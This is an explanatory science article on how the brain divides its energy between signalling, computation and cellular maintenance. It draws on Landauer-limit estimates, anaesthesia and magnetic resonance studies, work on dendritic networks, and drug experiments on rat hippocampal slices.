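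In the 2021 audit, a real neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times the ideal energy, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit, which is equivalent to between three and four million ATP molecules. This factor covers computation alone. Including communication would make it 36 times as large, or nearly 4 × 10⁹.

A gap this large doesn't mean that evolution could have built a neuron that runs on a hundred-millionth of the energy. Landauer's formula describes a very simple case, with two equally likely states and a single surrounding temperature. Other cases need other formulas, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A neuron also has to produce a reliable signal despite the random motion of its molecules. A physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, attributes much of the energy use to this need.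 It puts the measured energy for transmission between neurons at no less than a million times the thermal energy, kT, per bit.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a bit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the brain operates at 79% of ideal efficiency. It puts the power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, close to Levy and Calvert's total, but calculates a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts for the whole brain. The conclusions differ because the paper treats each new segment of a neuron's voltage waveform as erasing all the information in the previous one.

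At Landauer's limit, 2.37 watts would be enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or more than nine billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Levy and Calvert estimated in a preprint that each neuron communicates a little over seven bits per second. The larger number may correspond to physical changes in the membrane, but there is no evidence that other neurons can read nearly that much information from a spike train. The smaller number is more relevant for comparing brains with computers because it measures what a neuron passes on.

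Dividing energy by Landauer's limit gives only the maximum number of bits that could be erased. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (Street, 2020) used this calculation to question the common assumption that a spike carries at most one bit. Coefficient Giving used it to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match a brain. At the limit, 17 watts would allow about 6 × 10²¹ erasures a second, but this figure doesn't measure how many the brain performs.

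The online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that because brains are so efficient, advanced AI will use computing power and data in predictable, brain-like ways. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects the essay's thermodynamic analysis. Levy and Calvert's factor of 10⁸ supports the reply, at least for computation as they define it.

### Predicting the number of synapses

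Levy and Calvert also used bits per joule to predict how many inputs a neuron should combine. In the usual model of a neuron that adds up many inputs, as Levy, Berger and Fleidervish note, each doubling of the inputs yields only half a bit more information but doubles the energy used to add them. If adding were the only thing that used energy, a neuron would get the most bits per joule with few inputs. But sending a spike down a long axon takes the same energy however much information went into it, so when communication uses a lot of energy, it is more efficient to combine more inputs first.

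A simplified formula for this trade-off is:

bits per joule = (½ log₂ n) ÷ (a × n + b)

Here n is the number of inputs, a is the energy per input and b is the fixed energy for sending the result. Efficiency peaks when the total energy, an + b, equals an ln n.

Levy and Calvert made two predictions of how many synaptic transmissions it takes to fire a neuron, 2,500 and 2,000. In the simplified formula, the peak falls at 2,500 only if about 13% of the energy grows with the number of inputs. Computation accounts for less than 3% of the energy in the audit's two signalling categories, so other uses of energy would also have to grow with the number of inputs. Transmitter release and synapse growth are plausible examples, since a neuron with more synapses needs more of both.

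The predictions are in a reasonable range. If a neuron's inputs fire as often as it does, each of its synapses receives an average of one spike between the neuron's own consecutive spikes. If a rodent neuron also receives as many synapses as it makes, Attwell and Laughlin's figures of 8,000 synapses and a release probability of 0.25 give 2,000 transmissions per output spike. Lennie's human neuron, with 17,500 synapses and a probability of 0.5, would receive 8,750. Agreement within a factor of about four is encouraging, but it can't establish that evolution optimised this measure.

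### How the ratio depends on the definition

The ratio of 35 is much less certain than the finding that sending signals takes a lot of energy. In the cortical budget of Howarth and colleagues, currents through receptors account for 50% of signalling energy. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* likewise treats reversing these currents as the main use of energy in synaptic transmission. Communication and computation use about equal amounts of energy if all of that 50% counts as computation. Attwell and Laughlin's original figures, which attribute 34% to the effects of glutamate on the receiving neuron, give a ratio of about 2.

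Balasubramanian's commentary doesn't resolve this problem. He counts the energy for reversing excitatory currents as energy used for computation. He also cites Attwell and Laughlin's finding that spikes and their effects on receiving neurons account for most energy use, and classes these processes as communication. But excitatory currents are the main effect of a spike on a receiving neuron, so he counts the energy for reversing them as both computation and communication.

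A rough calculation shows that 0.1 watts is a low estimate for computation. Suppose that Lennie's 19 billion cortical neurons fire 1.2 times a second, the rate Yu and colleagues estimated, and that each spike requires 2,500 transmissions. If pumping out the sodium from each transmission takes 137,000 ATP, as Attwell and Laughlin calculated, the total is about 0.65 watts. At Lennie's own rate of 0.16 spikes a second, it falls to 0.09 watts. An estimate of 0.1 watts is therefore plausible only if neurons fire very infrequently or the currents are much smaller than those in the earlier budget. If computation used 0.65 watts and communication still used 3.5, communication would use about 5 times as much power as computation.

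Levy has drawn the boundary between communication and computation in more than one place. In the 2014 paper, he counted the currents that travel from the synapses to the start of the axon as communication, and only the adding-up of activated sodium channels there as computation. By that definition, communication accounts for 99.998% of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation.

Levy and colleagues had a physical reason for separating computation from communication at the start of the axon. If 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3.2 microvolts on average. Random thermal motion makes the voltage vary by about 3.8 microvolts, so an average input is about as large as the noise. They proposed that the last few inputs before a spike could therefore operate close to Landauer's limit. This relies on inputs adding up in a simple way, an assumption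 they called contentious.

All these definitions treat the single neuron as the unit that computes. But a group of neurons can recognise an object that none of them could recognise alone, and it does so by exchanging spikes. The spikes that count as communication between single cells are therefore also steps in the group's computation. Even the computation within each neuron, which uses 0.1 watts in total, depends on the 3.5 watts used for communication, because the inputs a neuron adds up are other neurons' outputs.

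Transmission can change a signal as well as carry it. At many synapses, the chance of releasing transmitter falls when spikes arrive in quick succession, so the receiving neuron responds more strongly to a sudden increase in firing than to a steady high rate. The audit counts transmitter release as communication, but this process also meets Balasubramanian's definition of computation because the output is a transformed version of the input. Axons can contribute to computation too, because spikes take different times to travel along different axons. If a neuron responds only when its inputs arrive together, these delays help determine whether it responds.

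### Dendrites that reduce communication

The distinction is still useful for asking why neurons have the shape they do. Many biological dendrites are active, meaning that their branches contain ion channels that can amplify or otherwise transform inputs before they reach the cell body. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such branches could reduce the number of signals neurons need to send. They used artificial networks, where they could change the neurons' structure while keeping the number of weights the same.

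A standard artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies one nonlinear function, such as setting negative totals to zero. In the dendritic version, each of K branches does this separately:

output = σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + σ(w_K · x + b_K)

Here x is the list of inputs, w and b are a branch's weights and offset, and σ is the nonlinear function. The neuron sends only the sum. Some information is usually lost, because other neurons don't receive each branch's contribution separately.

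A layer of N standard neurons with N inputs has N² weights, and giving each neuron K branches would multiply that by K. To keep the number of weights about the same, Wu and colleagues divided the number of neurons by √K, so a layer with 4, 16 or 64 branches per neuron had a half, a quarter or an eighth as many neurons. They made this change to ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At equal complexity, dendritic networks performed about as well as standard ones as long as they kept at least a quarter of the original ResNet-18's neurons. The pattern held after the researchers removed 85% of the weights, and they reached similar conclusions with other designs, including transformers.

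Earlier work had suggested that active dendrites let a network learn more. Wu and colleagues found little benefit when they compared networks with the same number of weights, and attributed the earlier gains mainly to sparse connections. They found an advantage in communication instead, because fewer neurons send fewer outputs to the next layer. *Mitigating Communication Costs* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that the dendritic design could reduce traffic to a graphics processor's main memory by a factor of √K.

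For the biological case, Wu and colleagues placed synapses at random in a square or cube and calculated the shortest branching path from each input neuron to its synapses. Networks with more branches per neuron needed less wiring. The calculation measured distance rather than ATP, and it left out the gathering of signals within the dendrites, for which there was too little data. It supports the idea that active dendrites save communication energy, but doesn't estimate how much they save in a real brain.

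In the experiments, networks with similar performance and the same number of weights differed fourfold in their number of neurons. Comparing the sizes of networks by counting neurons can therefore mislead, even when the networks are artificial and every part of them is used in the computation.

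## Energy use in living brains, from coma to demanding tasks

Researchers can also estimate the division by measuring how much energy a living brain still uses when signalling stops. Attwell and Laughlin took their figure for maintenance from such experiments, including some in which coma roughly halved the brain's energy use. However, coma and vegetative states are imperfect tests. The injury that caused them may have killed cells, which lowers energy use for reasons unrelated to signalling, and the surviving circuits may still be exchanging signals. Drugs that silence a healthy brain give a cleaner comparison.

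### Silencing a brain in steps

Astrup and colleagues gave dogs one drug after another in *Oxygen and glucose consumption related to Na+-K+ transport in canine brain* (1981). They measured oxygen and glucose use from the blood leaving the brain through the sagittal sinus, a large vein that drains the cortex. The calculation depends on how much the blood loses on its way through:

oxygen use = blood flow × (oxygen in arterial blood − oxygen in venous blood)

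The first drug was pentobarbital, a barbiturate anaesthetic, at a dose that flattened the electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. Synaptic transmission had stopped, but the pump still had to counter the leak of sodium and potassium. The second drug, lidocaine, is a local anaesthetic that blocks sodium channels. It lowered energy use by a further 15 to 20%, presumably because less sodium leaked in. Ouabain, a poison that blocks the pump itself, removed another 20 to 25%, and potassium built up outside the cells, as expected when the pumps stop. In total, about 40% of the silenced brain's energy had gone on pumping ions to counter leaks. The experiment did not identify what used the other 60%.

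The often-cited figure of about 45% for non-signalling energy, which Engl and colleagues repeat, goes back to this work. But 45% is a share of the brain's baseline energy use, whereas the 60% is a share of what a silenced brain uses. To convert one into the other, we need to know how much silencing lowered total energy use.

| Silenced brain's energy use, as a share of baseline | Ion leaks and pumping | Everything else |
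|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 33% | 13% | 20% |

The 45% figure holds only if pentobarbital cut energy use by a quarter. That is possible if the dogs were already lightly anaesthetised when the measurements began, but then 45% is not a share of an awake brain's energy use. If silencing the brain halves its energy use, the share drops to 30%.

The 60% may also include some work that only supports signalling. For example, ouabain would not directly stop the proton pumps that keep synaptic vesicles full, and these pumps can use a large share of a resting synapse's energy.

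Silencing a brain may also change how much energy its maintenance uses. A neuron that releases no transmitter has fewer vesicles to recycle and perhaps fewer worn proteins to replace, so maintenance would seem to use less energy than it does in a working brain. Blocking the pump may make maintenance seem to use more, because sodium and calcium build up inside the cells and coping with them takes energy. In brain slices, Engl and colleagues could see the effect of ouabain, which blocks the pump, on oxygen use only when the surrounding fluid contained no calcium.

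### ATP production under light and deep anaesthesia

Researchers can use magnetic resonance to measure how fast a brain makes ATP, without poisoning the brain's pumps. In a strong magnet, phosphorus nuclei give off radio signals whose frequency depends on the molecule they belong to, so ATP, free phosphate and phosphocreatine (a reserve from which cells can quickly rebuild ATP) produce separate signals.

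To turn these signals into a rate, researchers use a technique known as magnetisation transfer, which *In vivo X-Nuclear MRS Imaging Methods for Quantitative Assessment of Neuroenergetic Biomarkers* describes. They tune a radio pulse to the last phosphate on the ATP molecule, which wipes out that phosphate's signal but leaves the molecule intact. As ATP splits, phosphate without a signal joins the free phosphate, while phosphate that still has a signal leaves to form new ATP. The free phosphate's signal therefore shrinks, and it shrinks more when turnover is faster. Once the signal settles:

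k = (M₀ ÷ M − 1) ÷ T₁

Here M₀ is the free phosphate's signal without the pulse, M is its signal with the pulse, and T₁ is the time constant for its nuclei to recover their magnetisation. The fraction of free phosphate that becomes ATP each second is k. In *31P magnetization transfer magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, Chen, Stephenson and colleagues (2017) measured a T₁ of about 3 seconds in healthy adults. If the pulse reduced the signal by a third, k would be 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17% a second. Multiplying k by the amount of free phosphate gives the rate of ATP production.

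Du, Chen and colleagues (2008) used this kind of spectroscopy on rats. According to Scientific American's *Why Does the Brain Need So Much Power?*, deeply anaesthetised rats produced 50% less ATP than mildly anaesthetised ones. Wei Chen, a radiologist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the study, thought that the ATP still produced under deep anaesthesia went mostly to keeping cells alive. He suggested that this maintenance would take about a third of the ATP in a fully awake brain.

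Chen measured the halving but extrapolated the third, which amounts to assuming that an awake brain makes 1.5 times as much ATP as a mildly anaesthetised one. If an awake brain made no more than a mildly anaesthetised one, housekeeping would take half of the total, and if it made 2.5 times as much, housekeeping would take a fifth. Chen's housekeeping also includes the resting potential, which neurons still maintain under deep anaesthesia. When the resting potential is counted this way, the ion-based budget of Yu and colleagues puts non-signalling work at 31% of the energy used in human grey matter, close to Chen's third.

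Magnetisation transfer can overestimate ATP production because it counts phosphate that passes back and forth between the free pool and ATP during glycolysis, even when there is no net gain of ATP. *Assessing Metabolism and Injury in Acute Human Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that the technique gives rates well above other measurements in muscle, heart and liver. In the brain, average results agree with those from glucose use, but any such exchange that continued under deep anaesthesia would still make the housekeeping share look too large.

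### Following glutamate

Another magnetic resonance method tracks glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Researchers supply glucose containing carbon-13, a form of carbon that the scanner can detect. As cells burn the glucose, the carbon-13 enters glutamate. Neurons release some of this glutamate, and astrocytes take it up and convert it to glutamine. The rate at which carbon-13 enters glutamate shows how fast the brain oxidises glucose, and the rate at which it enters glutamine shows how fast neurons release glutamate and astrocytes recycle it.

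The two rates rise and fall together, in a relationship close to a straight line:

glucose oxidation = a + b × glutamate cycling

The constant a is the energy the brain would still use if glutamate signalling stopped, and b × glutamate cycling is the energy that depends on signalling. *Cerebral metabolism and consciousness* (2003), which covers experiments on awake humans and anaesthetised rats, concludes that about 80% of the energy from glucose oxidation supports events associated with glutamate transmission, leaving about 20% for everything else.

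*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that Hyder and colleagues (2013) examined rats and humans at different levels of activity and found that non-signalling processes used about a quarter as much energy as signalling. This again puts the non-signalling share at about a fifth of the total. If non-signalling use stays fixed while signalling varies, the ratio can hold at only one level of activity, so it makes most sense as a description of the awake brain.

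The gap between Chen's third and this fifth is not very large, given how much his figure depends on the rate assumed for awake rats. The tissue measured may also contribute to the gap, because including some white matter gives a larger non-signalling share than measuring the cortex alone.

The carbon method has its own bias, because it counts any energy use that rises with signalling as signalling. If busier synapses need more repair, the energy for that repair is included in b. Chen's method also counts any upkeep that slows under deep anaesthesia as signalling. Both methods would then underestimate maintenance.

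Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, attributes 60 to 80% of the brain's energy use to spike-driven glutamate cycling and the signalling that goes with it. He cautions that most of the cortex's electrical activity consists of voltage changes too small to trigger a spike, and that existing budgets leave out much of the work of inhibitory neurons and astrocytes. He also suspects that researchers underestimate the energy cells use to make new components. A human neuron can last for decades, but its ion channels and receptors wear out within minutes to weeks, so it must constantly replace them.

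### From anaesthesia to sleep

Under anaesthesia, neurons fire less as the brain uses less energy. In the touch area of the rat cortex, groups of neurons fired at 20 to 40 hertz in a high-energy state but at less than 10 hertz in a low-energy one, according to *Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness* (2009). The paper distinguishes the state of being conscious, which requires high energy use throughout, from the contents of consciousness at a given moment, which account for the much smaller changes that most brain-imaging studies measure.

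Sleep is harder to place on this scale, because the supply of fuel, the amount of ATP in a cell and how fast the cell uses it can all change separately. Takahashi, Ikoma and Matsui (2026), in *Energy paradox in REM sleep*, recorded fluorescent signals through the intact skulls of sleeping mice. During REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, blood volume in the cortex and the level of pyruvate (a fuel made from glucose) in astrocytes both rose, but ATP in neurons fell sharply.

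A falling ATP level means only that neurons used ATP faster than they made it. They might have received less fuel, made less ATP from it, or used more ATP. Takahashi and colleagues consider the first two unlikely because REM sleep seems to demand a lot of energy, but the recordings do not show which explanation is correct. For the same reason, nobody can infer a sleeping brain's energy use from its blood supply alone.

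### What a demanding task adds

Hans Berger, who introduced the human EEG in 1929, suspected that mental work "adds only a small increment" to the cortex's constant activity. More than 50 years before Raichle's essay, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues found that performing a task had little effect on the brain's total energy use.

Later researchers could measure glucose use in individual brain regions with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive molecule that resembles glucose. Cells take it up like glucose but can't break it down past the first step, so it accumulates, and the scanner measures how much has built up in each region. Jamadar and colleagues review this work and conclude that goal-directed tasks raise glucose use by only about 5%.

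Energy use can change much more in a single region than across the whole brain. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reports that a region's use of oxygen and glucose rarely changes by more than 25%, and puts the upper limit for the change in its energy use at about 50%. For the whole brain, the few available studies range from an increase of roughly 10% to no significant effect. The whole-brain change is smaller partly because other regions become less active. Many of these belong to the default mode network, a group of areas that are more active when people have no particular task.

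Blood flow studies can make the local increase in energy use look larger than it is. *Nonlinear coupling between cerebral blood flow, oxygen consumption, and ATP production* measured the human visual cortex during a task and found that blood flow rose by 52 to 65%, while energy demand rose by only about 15%. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common way of mapping brain activity, detects changes in blood oxygen that depend heavily on flow, so a bright spot on an fMRI map does not mean that the region is using much more energy.

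Making a task harder adds little to the brain's energy use. In one experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, metabolism and the links between brain networks changed mostly when people went from resting to an easy version of the task, and only slightly more when they moved on to a difficult version.

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a 5% increase in the brain's energy use raises the whole body's by about 1%. Measurements of whole-body energy use are consistent with an effect that small. Sitting and reading takes about as much energy as just sitting. Researchers who measured professional chess players during a match found no significant increase in energy use over rest, despite the popular claim that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments.

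The 5% figure is an average over many kinds of task, and some tasks probably use more energy. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* suggests that learning a new skill uses the most, and that this extra use can disappear with practice.

### The other 95%

The experiment can't show how much of the brain's energy goes to processing information, because it compares a brain doing an assigned task with a brain doing something else, and any activity that is equally strong in both conditions cancels out. Quanta Magazine nevertheless suggests that the share is only about a twentieth. It attributes the extra 5% to increased firing in the regions that a task needs and the remaining 95% to the brain's "base metabolic load", and it states that most of the brain's function goes to maintenance.

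The work on anaesthesia is a better test of what the 95% consists of. Deepening the anaesthesia in rats halved their brains' ATP production, whereas silencing a resting brain would save very little if nearly all its energy went on cellular maintenance. If the magnetic resonance estimates are right, signalling uses 67 to 80 of every 100 units of energy in an awake, resting brain. A task adds another 5 units, which raises the energy used for signalling by only 6 to 7.5% if maintenance stays the same.

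This makes sense because people resting in a scanner still hear the machine and feel the bed under them, and their minds wander. Muscles can shut down far more completely, and a resting muscle may use only one seventieth of the oxygen it uses in intense exercise. Quanta Magazine quotes Sharna Jamadar, who led the review, as saying that researchers once treated resting activity as noise but now know that "there is a lot of signal in that noise".

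Raichle calls this ongoing activity intrinsic, and his research helped show how organised it is. PET researchers usually subtracted a scan of a control state from a scan taken during a task, to find the regions where activity rose. Raichle instead subtracted task scans from resting scans, and kept finding the same areas near the middle of the brain, whatever the task. He put the early examples in a folder labelled "MMPA", for "mystery medial parietal area". A later analysis of nine PET studies, with 134 participants, mapped the wider set of regions where activity fell during tasks, which became known as the default mode network.

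Researchers then found similar organisation in the random-looking fluctuations of fMRI signals, which they had previously averaged away. Regions that work together during tasks also fluctuate together at rest. The pattern persists during sleep and under anaesthesia, so daydreaming can't be the main explanation. Spontaneous activity in the visual cortex of cats was as strong as the responses to images, and some of it formed the same patterns that appear when a cat looks at lines at a particular angle.

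Raichle thinks intrinsic activity mainly serves to interpret and predict events from very limited information. He cites estimates that about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it through the optic nerve, and only 10⁴ arrive in the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in that layer carry incoming visual information, so most of the activity there must come from elsewhere in the brain. Intrinsic activity may also help the brain respond quickly. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that a network that was almost silent between tasks would use less energy but respond sluggishly when a task began.

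Energy measurements partly support Raichle. They show that a resting brain signals a great deal, but not what the signals accomplish, and high energy use doesn't prove that an activity is useful. Organised fluctuations persist under anaesthesia, which could even mean that some of them need little thought of any kind. There is also evidence that spontaneous spikes help neurons avoid a toxic build-up of reactive oxygen species, which are by-products of energy production. If so, some spikes are cellular maintenance, although every energy budget includes them under signalling.

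Quanta Magazine points out that a 5% increase in the brain's energy use, kept up for 20 days, adds up to the energy it normally uses in a full day, which could matter to an animal with little food.

### Saving energy by coding less precisely

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) limited the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the animals had fallen to 85% of their starting weight. The mice could eat until they were full before each recording, so the results would reflect long-term shortage rather than immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded from individual neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

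The excitatory currents entering these neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, so the calculated energy needed to reverse them was also 29% lower. The neurons still fired at the same rate, and their spikes had the same shape. Padamsey and colleagues cite an estimate that excitatory currents account for 57% of the energy grey matter uses for electrical signalling. On that estimate, the saving would be about a sixth of the signalling energy.

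To check the calculation, they used mice whose neurons contained a fluorescent ATP sensor. They blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and measured how quickly the sensor's signal declined. It declined more slowly in the food-restricted mice, which confirmed that their neurons used ATP more slowly. However, the decline reflects every use of ATP, so it does not show whether the energy used for maintenance also changed.

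The currents were smaller because each AMPA receptor, the main type of channel that glutamate opens, let less charge through. To compensate, the neurons raised their electrical resistance by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and moved their resting potential 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* attributes the energy saving to looser control of the resting potential, but Padamsey and colleagues found no such saving. They calculated that maintaining the resting potential used about 4.9 × 10⁸ ATP molecules a second in well-fed mice and 5.2 × 10⁸ in food-restricted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

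The energy saving made the mice's vision less precise. A neuron in the visual cortex normally responds best to lines at one angle and much less to others. Because the voltage was closer to threshold and varied more from one viewing to the next, small inputs set off spikes more often, including inputs from lines at other angles. Neurons responded to a 32% wider range of angles, and the mice were worse at telling similar angles apart. So the same number of spikes can carry less precise information when less energy goes into producing them.

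Leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, seems to control the change. Food-restricted males had less of it, and giving them leptin restored the precision of their visual coding. The effect may not extend to all mice. In a follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, limiting the food of female mice did not significantly change their leptin levels, the energy use of their visual cortex or the precision with which its neurons responded to angles.

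## Experiments that block one maintenance process at a time

Experiments on whole animals give only a single figure for all the brain's maintenance, the share of energy not used for signalling, such as the roughly 45% usually attributed to Astrup's experiments on dogs. To break that figure down, researchers have blocked one process at a time in brain slices or cultured neurons and measured how much the cells' energy use fell.

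### What cells have to renew

Actin filaments give shape to dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Cells constantly renew these filaments. *Biophysical Modeling of Actin-Mediated Structural Plasticity Reveals Mechanical Adaptation in Dendritic Spines* (2024) gives a turnover time of about 40 seconds for most of the actin in spines, and about 17 minutes for a stable 5%. Microtubules, which serve as tracks for transport inside the cell, also grow and shrink, using GTP, a close relative of ATP.

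*Non-signalling energy use in the brain* (Engl and Attwell, 2015) reviewed estimates of actin's energy use, which ranged from under 1% of the brain's energy to half of a neuron's. The low estimate came from modelling, and the high one from an experiment in *Actin-ATP hydrolysis is a major energy drain for neurons* (2003). Bernstein and Bamburg stopped ATP production in cultured chick neurons and tracked the decline in the remaining ATP. Two drugs that slow actin turnover in different ways each reduced the ATP loss by about half, as did ouabain, which blocks the sodium-potassium pump.

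Actin probably uses less than half of a working brain's energy. Engl and colleagues point out that the method suppressed glutamate release, so the neurons used less energy on signalling and actin took a larger share. *Cytoskeletal Arrest* (2021) adds that embryonic cells build a lot of cytoskeleton as they grow, and that blocking actin also weakens excitatory receptors, so part of the drop in energy use may have come from reduced signalling. Calculations have also repeatedly given low estimates. *Energetics of the outer retina II* (2025) multiplied the number of actin filaments in a light-sensing cell by the rate at which they gain and lose units, and estimated that actin turnover uses only 1,400 to 5,800 ATP a second in the whole cell.

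Estimates of the share of the brain's ATP used on membrane lipids range from 2% to 25%. The 25% comes from Purdon and Rapoport, who attribute 12% to keeping phosphate groups attached to certain lipids, 8% to moving lipids between the membrane's two layers, which differ in composition, and 5% to recycling fatty acids.

Most estimates put the share of energy used for proteins lower, at 1 to 2%. But in *How energy determines spatial localisation and copy number of molecules in neurons*, Bergmann, Mousaei and colleagues (2025) modelled the energy that neurons use to make, move and break down proteins and the RNA that encodes them, and concluded that it is comparable to the energy used for spikes. In their model, building and breaking down a protein uses 5 ATP per amino acid. CaMKIIα, a protein involved in learning, has 478 amino acids and a half-life of about eight days, and an average spine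 contains about 32,000 copies. Replacing them as they wear out would take about 80 ATP a second per spine.

The two views may be closer than they sound. In Howarth and colleagues' revised energy budget, a spike uses about 119 million ATP molecules. A neuron firing once every two seconds would therefore use about 60 million a second on spikes, or about 2% of the same budget's total for a neuron firing four times a second. Protein turnover could use as much energy as spikes do in a quiet neuron and still be a small part of the total.

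Transport along axons probably uses little energy too, though nobody seems to have isolated its share. Bergmann and colleagues use a figure of 125 ATP a second for each cargo that motor proteins pull along a dendrite. If the motors in axons use energy at the same rate and cover a micrometre a second, moving a cargo one centimetre would take almost three hours and 1.25 million ATP, about 1% of the energy for one spike. Transport would reach 1% of a neuron's total energy use only if roughly a quarter of a million cargoes were moving at once.

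The proton leak in mitochondria uses up oxygen without producing any ATP. Mitochondria use the energy from food to push protons across their inner membrane, and normally make ATP as the protons flow back, but some protons return by other routes. In *The causes and functions of mitochondrial proton leak*, Brand, Chien and colleagues (1994) found that the leak accounted for 26% of oxygen use in rat liver cells. *Mitochondrial uncoupling, energy substrate utilization, and brown adipose tissue as therapeutic targets* (2025) reports that it accounts for up to 50% of mitochondrial oxygen use in skeletal muscle, and describes the leak in neurons only as intermediate. Budgets that count ATP leave out this loss, which oxygen measurements include.

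### Drugs on slices of rat hippocampus

Engl and colleagues were the first to measure the main maintenance processes with a single method. They cut slices 0.3 millimetres thick from the hippocampus (a part of the brain important for memory) of 10-day-old rats and kept them at body temperature under an oxygen-rich fluid. Oxygen diffused into each slice from above, and the cells used it on the way down. A fine probe measured the oxygen level at the surface and at three depths, as far as the middle of the slice. The faster the cells use oxygen, the more steeply its level falls with depth:

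D × d²c/dx² = V_max × c ÷ (c + K_m)

Here c is the oxygen concentration at depth x, D describes how quickly oxygen diffuses through the tissue, and K_m is the concentration at which oxygen use is half its maximum. Fitting the equation to the measured levels gives V_max, the slice's maximum rate of oxygen use. As a check, the researchers stopped the mitochondria from using oxygen. The concentration at the surface rose from 0.24 to 0.60 millimolar, close to that of the fluid above, and the concentration within the slice no longer varied with depth.

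They then applied a drug for each process and compared V_max before and after:

- Blocking actin turnover with cytochalasin D lowered oxygen use by 25%.
- Blocking microtubule turnover with nocodazole lowered it by 22%.
- Blocking lipid and protein synthesis together lowered it by 18%.
- Blocking protein synthesis alone made no detectable difference, so Engl and colleagues attributed most of the 18% to lipids.

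Oxygen use returned to about its starting level once the team washed the drugs out. A dose of glutamate at the end of each experiment then raised it by 50 to 70%, which showed that the cells could still respond. To check that cytochalasin D worked, the team filmed microglia, immune cells that use actin to constantly extend and retract their branches. The drug stopped this movement. In recordings from individual neurons, neither cytoskeletal drug changed how often excitatory currents occurred.

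The protein synthesis experiment detected no energy use, but it used four slices, and the measurements varied enough that it could have missed a share of around 5%. The result is therefore consistent with the usual estimates of 1 to 2%, but also with zero.

The 18% for lipids and Purdon and Rapoport's 25% measure different things, so the first doesn't support the second. The drug stops cells from making new fatty acids, whereas Purdon and Rapoport assigned 20 of their 25 percentage points to maintaining existing lipids. The lipid result is also the least reliable of the three, because it rests on five slices from two animals and the oxygen level at the surface rose by only 0.05 millimolar, about twice its usual drift over 15 minutes.

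Nocodazole dissolves microtubules, the tracks that motor proteins run on, so some of the 22% may be energy that the slices had been using for transport.

The 25% estimate for actin could be too high or too low. Bernstein and Bamburg had found that cytochalasin D saved less ATP than their other two drugs, because filaments can still gain and lose units at one end. Engl and colleagues chose it anyway, since latrunculin distorts cells more and jasplakinolide can promote filament growth and trigger cell death. This incomplete block would make the 25% estimate too low.

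A quarter of the slices' oxygen use seems too much to attribute to actin turnover alone. Cells make about five ATP per oxygen molecule, so that share corresponds to about 0.6 millimoles of ATP per litre of tissue per minute. If each actin unit uses one ATP per cycle and a cycle takes 40 seconds, the figure for spines, the tissue would need about 0.4 millimoles of actin units in filaments per litre, or 16 grams. Brain tissue is only about a tenth protein, so actin filaments would have to make up roughly a sixth of all its protein, which seems too much. Either actin turned over faster in these slices than in spines, or the drug also reduced energy use in other ways, perhaps by idling the motor proteins that pull on actin filaments.

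In the doctoral thesis *ATP consumption in the postsynaptic compartment of neurons*, Cotsirilos found that building actin filaments on the receiving side of synapses used nearly as much energy as the sodium-potassium pump there. This is some independent support for high energy use by actin, at least locally. However, dendritic spines contain a lot of actin, so the result doesn't show what share of the whole cell's energy actin uses.

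### From a slice to an adult brain

The percentages come from brain slices that were hardly signalling. When Engl and colleagues blocked synaptic currents, transmitter release or spikes in untreated slices, oxygen use did not detectably change. Cutting a slice severs most of the long connections that normally keep its neurons active. The slices used 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre per minute, compared with about 1.8 in anaesthetised rats and about 6 in the grey matter of awake adult rats.

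The table below shows what the measured savings would amount to in those animals if each process used the same absolute amount of oxygen there as in the slices.

| Process blocked | Share in the slice | Share in an anaesthetised rat | Share in awake adult grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actin turnover | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Microtubule turnover | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Lipid and protein synthesis | 18% | 5% | 1% |
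| All of these | 65% | 17% | 5% |

The 5% is far below the 25% usually assumed for housekeeping in ion-based budgets. The slices' entire energy use, including pumping, comes to about 2.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while Howarth and colleagues allowed 6.8 for housekeeping alone. Adult tissue may need much more upkeep than these slices did. The housekeeping figure may also include things that aren't upkeep in the usual sense, such as the mitochondrial leak, because it comes from measurements of total energy use in silenced brains. Or the slices may have been using less energy than normal. Slices of cerebellum from rats of the same age have used 1.3 millimoles of oxygen per litre per minute, almost three times as much as these slices.

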